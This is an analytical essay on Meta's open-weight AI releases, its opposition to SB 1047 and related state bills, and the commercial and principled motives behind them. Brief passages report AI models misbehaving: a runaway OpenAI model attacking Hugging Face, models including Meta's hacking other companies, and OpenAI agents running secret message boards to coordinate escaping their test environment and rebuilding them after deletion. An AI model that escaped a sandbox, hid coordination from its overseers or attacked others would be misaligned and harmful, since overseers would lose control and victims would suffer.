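# Meta's open-weights strategy and its opposition to state AI safety bills

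## Meta, open-weight models and the question of motive

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also builds large AI models. Since 2023 it has let outsiders download many of them, first the Llama family and, since August 2026, some of its newer Muse models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that advanced AI should be widely available rather than controlled by a few. Over the same period, Meta has opposed state bills that would impose safety duties on the companies building the largest models. The best known is California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later.

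Meta says such bills would punish openness, but there are less flattering explanations. Meta may give models away to hurt competitors who sell them, and oppose whatever gets in the way of that. Or it may dislike lawsuits and compliance costs, as most large companies do, and cite openness because it makes a good argument. More than one of these explanations could be true, which makes Meta's motive hard to determine.

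### Weights, and what it means to release them

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) similarly defined a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion weights, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

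Anyone who has the weights can run the model without an internet connection and without asking Meta's permission each time. They need suitable hardware, which for Muse Spark Open can be as little as two high-end Apple desktop computers. They can also change how the model behaves by training it further on their own data, a process called fine-tuning.

Outsiders can download the weights of an open-weight model. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers use the model through an app or a paid programming interface (API). The leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, as is Muse Wonder, which Meta launched three days before Muse Spark Open. *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that developers use Muse Wonder through Meta's API, and that a stronger version is available only to subscribers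 of Meta's coding product. The price tracker ModelIndex, in *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026), listed Muse Wonder at $4 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $20 per million output tokens.

Meta usually calls its downloadable models "open source", and much of the industry uses the term the same way. Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, explain it as industry parlance for making a technology's building blocks available for public download. Programmers traditionally use the term more strictly. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition, requires that anyone may use the software for any purpose and that they get the source code, the readable text from which a programmer can understand and rebuild the program. Weights are a poor substitute for source code because nobody can tell from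 816 billion numbers what data the model learned from, or use them to repeat the training. The Initiative's 2024 definition for AI systems therefore asks for the training code and a detailed account of the training data as well as the weights.

Meta's open-weight models also differ in their licences. Meta released the small model Muse Glimmer in August 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). Muse Spark Open came out two months later under Meta's own licence, with what the company calls "limited commercial terms". Both are called open-weight because people can download the weights, but the term doesn't specify what they may legally do with them.

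A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. If the owner of a closed model finds a dangerous fault, it can patch the model, cut off a customer or shut the model down, because every request passes through its servers. Meta can take down its own download page and sue people who break the licence, but it cannot find or disable every copy that others have downloaded.

Meta trains its models to refuse help with bomb-making, scams and cyberattacks. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, a newsletter article from the summer of 2024, points out that fine-tuning easily removes these refusals, and that Meta probably cannot stop someone who downloads a model from doing this.

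Many users want this same lack of control. A business that builds on downloaded weights need not worry that the supplier will raise the price, withdraw the model or forbid the use. Sometimes this matters for safety as well. *扎克伯格：与中国相比，美国有个明显劣势* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a Reuters account of an attack by a runaway OpenAI model on Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models. The closed models restricted cybersecurity work, so Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model. Any rule that makes release harder involves some loss of these benefits, and people who disagree about such rules often disagree about whether that loss outweighs the harm the rule prevents.

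### Where Meta's money comes from

Advertising pays for Meta's models. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $201.0 billion for 2025, of which $196.2 billion, or 97.6%, came from advertisements on its own apps. The share was about the same in July to September 2026, when advertising brought in $63.1 billion of a total $64.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a Deficit* (2026).

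OpenAI and Anthropic largely depend on selling access to their models. A free model of similar quality takes sales from them, and publishing their own best weights would mean giving away their product. When Meta began releasing Llama, by contrast, it wanted good models to run its apps and place its advertisements, and letting outsiders have the weights made little difference to what advertisers would pay.

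That contrast is now weaker than it was in 2024. In July 2026 Meta opened an API that lets outside developers use its models (*Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, 2026), and Muse Wonder followed in October at the prices above. The sums are still small. Meta's apps earned $1.0 billion from sources other than advertising in April to June 2026, out of total revenue of $60.8 billion (Meta, 2026). But Zuckerberg used the same results to promote "entirely new enterprise opportunities". Meta now has something to lose by giving models away, so its behaviour since the API opened is better evidence of its motives than its earlier behaviour.

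### SB 1047 in outline

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The bill aimed to make developers of the most powerful models guard against catastrophic harms: mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage; comparable damage from a model acting with little human oversight; and other harms of similar gravity. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, test their models and submit to outside audits, and the state's attorney general could have sued those who did not comply.

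The bill would have covered few models. In the version that passed, a covered model was one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million. A sufficiently large and expensive fine-tuning of a covered model also counted. The largest model Meta had released by then, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations by Meta's own figure, as Understanding AI noted, or 38% of the threshold. Meta was objecting to rules for models it had yet to build, though at the rate models were growing, the next generation might well have exceeded the threshold.

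The bill changed as it moved through the legislature. The Senate passed an early version 32 to 1 in May. That version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, so it would have applied to more models as methods improved. Wiener dropped that language in the Assembly and added the $100 million condition. He made other concessions over the summer. Some critics kept attacking provisions that had already been removed, so objections should be judged against the text at the time they were made.

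Meta opposed the bill by letter in June. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* records opposition from Google, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders, while the eminent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. The Assembly passed the final text by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

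Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting that it used size as a stand-in for danger. Newsom (2024) wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and allowed that a California-only approach might be warranted. His message does not mention open-weight models, so although Meta got the outcome it wanted, the veto does not support its argument about openness.

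Meta continued to oppose state regulation after SB 1047. California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025, and New York has enacted the RAISE Act. Both differ from SB 1047 in ways that make them useful comparisons.

### What each motive predicts

If Meta's leaders sincerely believe that open models are better for the world, Meta should object to the parts of a bill that burden open release, such as responsibility for what strangers do with a downloaded model, and have no particular objection to the rest. Its opposition should fade if legislators remove those parts. Meta should also keep releasing its models whether it is ahead of its rivals or behind them. A sincere believer in openness might still hold back a particular model as too dangerous, but a pattern of holding models back when they become worth selling would be evidence against the leaders' sincerity.

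The commercial explanation is that AI models complement Meta's apps. A product becomes more valuable when its complement is cheaper or better, as cars do when petrol is cheap. Meta would therefore gain if models were cheap and interchangeable, and it can help make them so by giving its own away, a strategy economists call commoditising a complement. If this explanation is right, Meta should release its models freely when rivals have a better product to sell, and be more reluctant once its own is the better product. It would also have a reason to fight rules that make release expensive, for as long as release is useful to it, but no particular reason to fight a rule that falls equally on everyone or mainly on its closed rivals.

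Meta may also want to avoid liability and cost. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 1047, told The Markup: "liability is alien to tech. That's what they're worried about." Gandhi was a party to the fight, so this is only a hypothesis. If it is right, Meta will also oppose rules that have nothing to do with weights, such as those on children's use of chatbots, and companies with no open models to protect will raise similar complaints. Fear of liability might explain Meta's opposition to bills, but it cannot explain the releases, because a company that cared only about its legal exposure would not publish weights and put its product permanently beyond its control.

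These predictions largely overlap. SB 1047 would have placed duties on developers for some altered copies of their models as well as the originals, and Understanding AI wrote in July 2024 that the only way to comply might be to withhold the weights. A company would object to that whether it believed in openness, wanted to drive down the price of rivals' models, or worried about legal liability. Meta's objection is therefore almost no evidence of which motive mattered most.

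A piece of evidence multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of how likely each made it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company that believes in openness would object to the clause on altered copies 95% of the time, and that a company that merely feared lawsuits would object equally often. The ratio is 1, so any number of such objections would leave the odds unchanged. Now suppose that the believer would oppose a rule about chatbots for children 20% of the time, and the company that feared lawsuits 80% of the time. Meta's opposition to that rule would then multiply the odds in favour of lawsuit avoidance by four.

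The most useful evidence comes from cases where the possible motives would lead Meta to act differently. These include how Meta treated bills that would not touch weights, whether it softened when amendments protected open models, and what it did with its own releases when its market position changed. There is a record to examine on the releases. Meta changed strategy after Llama 4 was poorly received in 2025, and Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, treats the October release as a change back.

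Meta, which had more than 75,000 employees in mid-2026, is also unlikely to have a single motive. Its researchers may believe in openness while its finance department values the savings and its lawyers worry about regulation in California. A company that profits from openness will also find it easy to hire and promote people who believe in it. The question that can be answered is which of these considerations best predicts what Meta does, especially when they conflict.

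### Interested arguments can be right

Meta's motives do not settle whether it was right about SB 1047, since anyone can check its claims against the text of the bill. People without Meta's stake also said similar things. Understanding AI, after a week of interviews with both sides, concluded that the bill could discourage companies from releasing large open-weight models. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argued that such models help smaller companies compete. Her agency was suing Meta for monopolisation at the time, so she had little reason to favour the company.

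Someone can agree that SB 1047 would deter some releases without opposing it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepted that possibility but told Understanding AI that if the bill stopped a release, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped." He and the bill's opponents disagree about how dangerous the models are, which doesn't depend on Meta's financial interests.

Meta's interest in the outcome matters more when a claim rests on the company's word. Only Meta knows what compliance would cost it, or whether it would really stop releasing models if a bill passed, and a company fighting a bill has strong reason to exaggerate both the cost and the likelihood that it would stop. Motive also matters to a legislator deciding what to offer. An exemption for open-weight models should end Meta's opposition if its concern is openness, but if its concern is liability, Meta will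 take the exemption and keep fighting the rest of the bill.

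## What Meta's leaders say about why they release models openly

Zuckerberg has explained Meta's open releases several times, and his reasons have shifted along with Meta's position. His fullest early explanation is *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter he published on 23 July 2024 alongside Llama 3.1. The California Assembly was then considering SB 1047, which Meta had already opposed, but Zuckerberg did not name the bill. He addressed developers choosing a model to build on and governments deciding whether to restrict open models.

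### The letter of July 2024

Zuckerberg begins his argument with the history of Linux, the free operating system. Large computer companies once sold their own closed versions of Unix, an older system. Developers adopted Linux because it was cheap and they could change it, and it then overtook the closed versions because so many people were improving it. Today it runs most of the cloud and, through Android, most phones. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop the same way, with Llama in the role of Linux.

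The comparison with Linux is only partly right. A programmer who fixes a fault in Linux can send the fix to the project's maintainers, who can then share it with everyone. Someone who fine-tunes Llama gets a better copy for their own purposes, but nobody has a routine way to merge thousands of such copies back into the original. Meta trained each new Llama in its own data centres at its own expense, so everyone else depended on its decisions to train and release the model. The comparison is right about the growth of tools around a common standard, since chip makers and cloud companies do tune their products for a popular open model.

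He lists the practical advantages to developers of holding the weights, such as independence from suppliers and keeping sensitive data in-house. Developers can also use Llama for distillation, which means training another model, usually a smaller one, on its outputs. He said running the largest Llama 3.1 model cost about half as much as running GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model. These are good reasons for developers to want open weights, but they don't explain why Meta would supply them.

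Zuckerberg describes building apps for Apple's phones as a formative experience. Apple takes a cut of developers' sales, and he blames its rules for blocking products Meta wanted to ship. He did not want Meta's next generation of products to depend on a rival's AI in the same way. He argued that keeping Llama private would not have solved this, because without outside users nobody would build the surrounding tools, and Llama would end up like the closed versions of Unix. He also expected AI to stay so competitive that releasing any one model would give up little advantage. He said Meta had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its data-centre designs and letting suppliers standardise on them.

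Zuckerberg's most quoted commercial reason is that Meta did not earn its money by selling access to models. He wrote in the letter that release therefore "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research" as it would for closed providers (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). He then suggested that this is one reason several closed providers lobby governments against open source. It is reasonable to infer his rivals' political motives from their business models, and the reasoning applies equally well to Meta.

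He turned to the rest of the world only after this. He argued that open models would spread the benefits of AI and keep power out of the hands of a few companies. He also argued that they would be safer, though his critics dispute almost every step of his reasoning. Closing American models to keep them from China would fail, he wrote, because China is good at espionage, the weights fit on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are easy to steal from. He thought the likely result would be that large companies and hostile states had the best models while start-ups and universities went without. But the risk of theft could instead be a reason for companies to guard their weights better, since weights China might steal are less useful to it than weights it will certainly download.

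The commercial passages need not undermine the principled ones. Developers deciding whether to build on Llama needed to believe that Meta would keep releasing it, and a company that profits from releasing models is more likely to continue than one that is merely being generous. Zuckerberg's candour about Meta's interests therefore did not hurt him with this audience. It is useful as evidence because he tied the policy to facts that could change. If Meta started selling access, or if one lab pulled far enough ahead that a release did give away an advantage, part of his 2024 case would no longer hold.

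### The conditions he attached

Zuckerberg never promised to release every model, and Nolan recalls him saying on a 2024 podcast that a significant change in what models could do might make it unsafe to release them openly.

On 30 July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg published *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter about superintelligence, meaning hypothetical AI that surpasses people at every intellectual task. Most of the letter is about giving everyone a personal AI, but people noticed its statement that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

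On Meta's earnings call the same day, JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked whether Zuckerberg's thinking on open source had changed. Zuckerberg said it had not particularly changed, since Meta had always released some models and kept others, according to the official transcript (Meta, 2025). He then gave two reasons for keeping more of them. The first was that some models were getting too big for most outsiders to use, so Meta would have to wrestle with whether sharing them was helpful or "really just primarily helping competitors". The second was safety, which he said was something to take seriously as real superintelligence gets closer.

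Zuckerberg's remark about competitors is among the most informative things he has said about openness. A year earlier he had told developers that helping competitors was nothing to worry about. Someone who wants AI to spread widely should be content for competitors to have it, or should at least need a different reason for holding back. Zuckerberg may have been adjusting to his listeners both times, since investors like to hear that a company protects its returns and developers like to hear about openness. The concern about size did not last either. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, is about twice as large as the biggest Llama 3.1 model.

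A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2025) read the 2025 letter as a change of business plan. Meta had committed fully to an open Llama, but was now hinting that it would keep its best work, which would draw on what only Meta knows about its users, closed. On this reading, the letter's sentence about care concerned both safety and profit.

Others doubted that Zuckerberg took superintelligence seriously enough to worry about it. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* noted that he talked about smart glasses while other executives talked about curing cancer. Citing Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, the newsletter also reported that the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI lab, turned down Facebook partly because they felt Zuckerberg did not share their ethical concerns about AI. It added that in 2014 he told Elon Musk that talk of dangerous superintelligence made little sense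 when neural networks were so far from it. Max Kesin, who works on machine learning at Meta, replied to the newsletter that Zuckerberg is more thoughtful in private.

Facebook had no language models to protect in 2014, so if Zuckerberg already thought the dangers were exaggerated, he did not make up that opinion to fight a California bill ten years later. But his record also makes it harder to believe that safety was the main reason for caution in 2025.

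### The article and essay of 2026

A year later, Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) reported on a video advertisement, released on 23 July, that contrasted Meta's optimism with the fear its rivals promote. Five days later, in the Wall Street Journal article *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg (2026) argued that the question is who will have superintelligence, and that if only a handful of institutions had it, they would dominate economics, science and politics. He thought that giving everyone full access would work best over time for cybersecurity and most other risks, but for biological risks he wanted governments and other institutions to coordinate more on deploying capable models responsibly.

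Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, the 6,500-word essay that followed on 10 August, makes the same case at greater length. Its central idea is the balance of power. Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they would win cases they ought to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would work better than they do now. He applies the same reasoning to hackers, businesses and states. The marketing news site PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and 16 of "open source".

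The main argument of Zuckerberg's essay supports open weights less than it first appears to. He promises everyone a personal agent that Meta would provide free or cheaply, with an auction setting the price of extra computing. Meta could do that with a closed model inside WhatsApp. In 2024, he argued for control, saying developers should hold the weights so that no vendor could cut them off. By 2026, he argued mostly for access, which any company with a popular app can promise. On the weights themselves, he said that Meta strongly supports open source and would "resume releasing some open source models soon".

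Zuckerberg's policy proposals are more specific. One concerns distillation, which lets a company acquire some of a stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. American labs resent Chinese companies distilling their models. Anthropic accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of it, and the Trump administration has promised a crackdown, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026). Zuckerberg defends distillation as part of a general freedom to learn from whatever one can observe, which is consistent with his promoting it as a selling point of Llama in 2024. The principle is also convenient, since it favors companies that are behind over those that are ahead. Meta's response when rivals want to distil its best closed models will be better evidence of its commitment to the principle than his essay is.

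Zuckerberg also opposes restricting Americans' use of foreign open models, which in practice mostly means Chinese ones. Of his positions, this is the hardest to explain simply as protecting Meta's products, because a ban would remove the strongest competition for its own downloadable models. Someone who believed in openness would take this position, but so would a company that wanted AI models to be cheap and did not much care who made them. He does want to put Chinese labs at a disadvantage in other ways, through export controls on advanced chips and fewer restrictions on training data for American developers.

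The essay's passage on competition with China is hard to reconcile with the 2024 letter. In the essay, Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" and warns that delaying American releases by a month could endanger it. In 2024 he said that releasing a model gives away little. If two months matter that much, it seems strange to publish the weights of a leading model, which Chinese labs can download the same day. Meta could publish only models that its best closed ones have already surpassed, but then its openness would not extend to its best models. Or Zuckerberg could reply that leadership means having the world build on American models, and he does say that wide distribution is how American values will spread. That reply would justify the releases, but it would make the two-month lead much less important than he says it is.

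He accepts more regulation than his opponents sometimes acknowledge. He says labs should provide the government with intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) and with engineers to help secure critical systems before release. They should also help the police find people who misuse their models. Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and check each release against them, and he would like to see something similar across the industry. He resists a fixed review process that could delay a launch. He does not mention state laws.

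Everything on that list depends on the labs' goodwill. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so the directors who would check him owe him their seats. Nothing in the essay gives an outsider a power comparable to the attorney general's right to sue under SB 1047. A month later the chief executives of several labs signed a safety statement at the White House. *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg wrote the statement. Yank-Jacobs considers it toothless, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

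That September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also called for pacing AI development, but Zuckerberg declined to join them. He said each company was responsible for making its own technology safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He expected competition to push companies to do this. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, describes this view as close to that of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. The argument is that people will not want agents that ignore their wishes, so labs have a "strong natural incentive" to fix them. Zuckerberg named legal liability as the other safeguard, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*.

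This is an odd thing to hear from a company whose opponents think it is terrified of liability, but it makes more sense if he meant existing law. Under ordinary liability rules, a victim sues after the harm and has to show that the developer was responsible, whereas SB 1047 would have imposed duties on the developer before anything went wrong.

### Whether open release makes people safer

Zuckerberg makes his safety argument in both the 2024 letter and the 2026 essay. It consists of several claims, and a reader can accept some without accepting the others.

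He starts with accidents. He argues that because anyone can inspect an open model, more people will find its faults, as has happened with open-source software. But faults in a model aren't visible in its weights the way software faults usually are in code. Openness still helps with finding them, because researchers who hold the weights can run experiments that no API permits, and some of them couldn't study capable models at all without open releases. It helps less with fixing faults, because finding one doesn't repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

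On deliberate misuse, Zuckerberg said in 2024 that models should be compared with search engines, and that a model trained on public information does harm only if it helps an attacker more than searching would. Critics mostly accept the comparison but say that models do give attackers more help than searching. Zuckerberg conceded that models might one day help individuals devise new kinds of harm. At that point, he wrote, safety would depend on defenders having more computing power than attackers. If everyone has similar models, governments and large companies can run far more copies than a criminal can.

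This is plausible in cybersecurity, where defenders can scan their own systems with the same tools. Hugging Face used an open model to defend itself. But an attacker can use a flaw as soon as a model finds it, while a hospital may take months to install the patch. Zuckerberg expects the problem to fade once AI makes most code verifiably secure. That may well happen, but he doesn't explain how people would cope in the years before then.

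Biology is a harder case for Zuckerberg because more computing power does not immunize people against a pathogen. In his essay, he proposes controlling physical materials, approving new treatments faster, and adjusting if harmful examples appear. He notes that attackers have been able to make dangerous compounds for decades and rarely have, perhaps because there is no money in it. Another possible reason is that it's difficult. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s, with no prospect of profit, and failed because it lacked the skill that a capable model would supply.

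Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, criticizes the plan to adjust later. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which competes with Meta. He writes that Zuckerberg never explains how to handle "a harm we can’t iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. The objection is stronger for open weights than for AI in general, because after a first attack Meta could change its next release but the attacker would keep the old one. Zuckerberg can still point to controls on materials, and if those controls worked well enough, the model would matter much less. This is probably the main crux, because people who think laboratories and suppliers can stop an attack have much less to fear from open weights than people who think knowledge is the last real barrier.

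Zuckerberg again appeals to competition to answer a separate worry, that people could lose control of AI. He says many agents with different owners would check one another, so no single system could take over. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, asked in The Philadelphia Inquirer what makes Meta think anyone could control something so much more capable than people. He pointed to recent cases of AI models, including one of Meta's, hacking other companies. If nobody can reliably control one such system, having many is not obviously safer. For them to check one another, they would have to be misaligned in different directions and unable to cooperate against their owners.

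Zuckerberg sees part of this problem. He writes that an AI that improves itself might get so much more out of each computer that it outweighs everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta and other labs build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement, while directing most of their capacity to people's own goals. But in the scenario he describes, a small share of the hardware beats a large one, so reserving most of the hardware for the public would not protect them unless several labs reached the same point at about the same time. He mentions that possibility but does not show that it is likely.

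He also claims that the market will solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Nobody will trust an agent that works against them, he argues, so if billions of people use agents, the problem must have been solved. This defines alignment as serving the user, so an agent that helps its user build a weapon would count as aligned. Zuckerberg allows for "important legal and safety boundaries", but fine-tuning can remove them from a downloaded model. Platformer also describes Meta's own apps as hugely profitable and "more tolerated than they are admired", which suggests that billions of people will use a product even if it isn't good for them.

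Zuckerberg's remaining argument is that the alternative to open release is worse. He presents the choice as one between spreading superintelligence widely and concentrating it to an extreme degree, but there are many possibilities in between. Several closed labs compete today, and regulating them would not merge them into one. His supporters can reply that a handful of labs is still very few, and that all of them can cut off a customer and answer to the same government. Someone who fears governments and monopolies more than terrorists and runaway AI could accept every objection above and still prefer open release.

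### Yann LeCun's case

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist during the fight over SB 1047, attacked the bill more bluntly than Zuckerberg did. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with two of the bill's supporters, Hinton and Bengio. LeCun wrote on X that rules on AI research rested on an illusion of existential risk spread by a few think-tanks. He argued that governments should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology, and that developers would stop sharing their models if they were liable for whatever others built with them.

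His first argument against existential risk was that language models are nowhere near dangerous, because they don't understand the physical world and cannot really plan. His second was that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. In people that wish comes from evolution, he said, so engineers can build capable machines without it. Bengio and others reply that a system could be dangerous without such a wish, because almost any goal gives it reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources. The claim about planning now looks weak. Platformer reported that in 2026 OpenAI's agents set up secret message boards to coordinate a hack out of their test environment, and rebuilt the boards after the company deleted them.

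Regulating applications works well for medical devices and cars, which companies sell for a specific purpose. It works less well for the harms SB 1047 covers, because someone planning to attack a power grid would not submit the application for approval.

LeCun almost certainly meant what he said. He published a version of the argument about domination in 2019, years before Llama existed. In November 2025, days after newspapers reported that he was leaving Meta, he still accused Anthropic of frightening people so that regulators would eliminate open models. He then left to run his own start-up. But LeCun did not set Meta's policy, and a company can have a sincere scientist defend a position that it holds for other reasons.

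### Critics who reject the argument, and critics who share it

Most of the hostile reactions to the August essay called it self-serving. 404 Media described it as one of a series of essays that Zuckerberg writes to serve his company's purposes. PPC Land pointed out in its headline that the essay never mentions advertising, which brings in nearly all of Meta's revenue.

Newton made the most detailed version of the charge, matching each proposal to something Meta wants:

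- Faster approval of data centres would help Meta's plans to sell computing capacity.
- Export controls on chips would hold back its Chinese rivals.
- Looser rules on training data would help against the writers and artists who are suing it.
- Legal protection for distillation would let it learn from the leading labs.

Zuckerberg's positions do match Meta's interests, which Newton says is what one should expect from a chief executive. But the match is weak evidence about his sincerity, because people tend to believe in policies that are good for them, and a sincere Zuckerberg would have produced much the same list. Positions that don't fit Meta's interests are better evidence, and Newton's list leaves out one of them, the refusal to restrict Chinese models. Newton also reports that Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, was among more than 1,100 employees of AI companies who asked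 the government in July to develop a framework for slowing AI down, which complicates any claim about what Meta believes.

Critics who agree with Zuckerberg about openness are harder for him to dismiss. In Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), Mike Masnick accepts nearly everything in Zuckerberg's passages on open models but calls him the wrong messenger. He writes that Facebook did more than any other company to close off the open web and took legal action against people who built on top of Facebook. Masnick thinks Zuckerberg discovered the dangers of concentrated power around the time Meta stopped holding the power that mattered.

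The digital rights group Fight for the Future (2026) also endorses open-source AI, though the group says it has worked to destroy Meta's business model. Matt Lane, its senior policy counsel, suspects that Zuckerberg is copying Google's Android strategy of giving away the core software to win the market, then adding parts that the company controls. If everyone ends up on Meta's AI, he argues, the public will have lost even if the software is fully open. Battelle Media's *The Valley Is Terrified of AI* (2026) similarly complains that executives across the AI industry promise to empower individuals, but only through their own products.

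The suspicion about timing predates the essay. In July 2024, The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* reported that doubters said Meta embraced openness because it had come late to AI. Unlike the general charge of self-interest, this claim implies that Meta will lose enthusiasm for openness as it catches up.

### What his words can show about motive

Yank-Jacobs sees at least two ways to read the August essay: as cynical cover for business interests or as a sincere expression of confused values. He is inclined to distrust Zuckerberg's principles because they have changed before. In 2018 Zuckerberg promised to police Facebook more actively, and by 2019 he was warning that platforms policed too much. This shift makes his stated principles a weaker guide to what Meta will do next. It doesn't show which reading is right, since people also change their minds sincerely, often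 in ways that suit their interests.

The essay's text doesn't show which motive is the real one either. Meta's chief executive would be expected to praise openness in public under any of them, because doing so is easy and pleases developers and some regulators. Stronger evidence comes from statements he made before he had anything to gain, statements that go against Meta's interest, and the conditions he has named for withholding a model. The refusal to restrict Chinese models is evidence that he believes in openness, because it goes somewhat against Meta's interest, while the worry about helping competitors is evidence that he doesn't.

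In 2024, one reason Zuckerberg gave for openness was that selling access to models was not Meta's business. The August 2026 essay does not repeat this claim, which would have been harder to make a month after Meta opened its API.

The earliest evidence, from 2014, suggests that Zuckerberg and LeCun have long thought people exaggerate the dangers of advanced AI. This belief is easy to confuse with a belief in openness. Someone who holds it will oppose a safety bill whether or not the bill affects open models, and even if they aren't worried about lawsuits. This makes Meta's response to other bills harder to use as a test of its motives. When Meta opposes a rule on catastrophic risk that doesn't restrict open weights, it may be avoiding liability, or its leaders may simply think the risk is imaginary. Rules on children's use of chatbots are a clearer test, because doubting superintelligence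 is no reason to oppose them.

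## Why giving models away can pay

Zuckerberg told developers in 2024 that publishing Llama did Meta little harm because selling access to models was not Meta's business. That doesn't explain what Meta would gain. The usual explanation is an idea that software companies acted on long before Llama.

In *Strategy Letter V* (2002), Joel Spolsky, a former Microsoft manager, explained why large public companies were paying programmers to write software that anyone could have for free. He argued that the software was a complement to something else these companies sold. A company wants its products' complements to be as cheap as possible, and they are cheapest when many competitors sell indistinguishable versions. He concluded that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements."

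Microsoft licensed its operating system to IBM but kept the right to license it to others, and soon hundreds of firms were making machines that ran it. Computers became cheap and interchangeable, and their makers' profits shrank while Microsoft sold more copies of its operating system. Netscape gave away its web browser in 1994 because it hoped to make money on server software.

Android is the closest precedent for Meta. Google charges phone makers no licence fee for the operating system and earns its money elsewhere, mostly from advertising. Rickard's *Commoditizing Your Complements in the Cloud Era* lists Android and the Chrome browser among the projects that Spolsky's principle explains. *Laws of Tech*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, makes the same point about Google's free projects in general, arguing that anything that makes browsing on a phone cheaper or easier gives Google more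 chances to show advertisements. But Google ties its own apps and app store to most Android phones, and Meta has no comparable hold over a downloaded model.

The fact that openness would profit Meta does not prove that Meta chose it for profit. Spolsky concedes that Netscape's managers may not have known what they were doing, and that its programmers may have hit on a profitable scheme by accident. He also describes how Sun Microsystems worked against its own business. Sun made its money from hardware, yet it promoted the Java programming language, which lets the same program run on anyone's hardware.

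### A worked example

Suppose customers need both an AI model and a service that runs on it, and neither costs anything to supply. They buy 120 units minus the sum of the two prices. If the model costs *m* and the service costs *s*, the service seller earns *s* × (120 − *m* − *s*). That is largest when

*s* = (120 − *m*) / 2,

and at that price the seller earns *s*².

A separate company selling the model makes the same calculation for its own price. Only when each charges 40 can neither seller earn more by changing its price alone. Customers then pay a combined price of 80 per unit and buy 40 units, and each seller earns 1,600.

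If somebody then publishes an equally good model for free, the service seller raises its price to 60. Customers now pay 60 in total instead of 80, so they buy 60 units and the service seller earns 3,600. That is 2,000 more than before, so it would pay up to 2,000 to make the model free. The company that was selling the model loses its entire 1,600. Together, the two sellers had been earning only 3,200, because each set its price without considering the sales the other would lose.

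A firm that owned both the only model and the service would also earn 3,600, because it would care only about the total price and would set that at 60. It would gain nothing by publishing the model and would lose whatever other businesses would have paid for access. Publishing therefore suits a company that has a strong service but cannot lead in models. The case for it weakens once the company has a strong model of its own to sell, and if outsiders would pay enough, the company would do better to keep the model closed.

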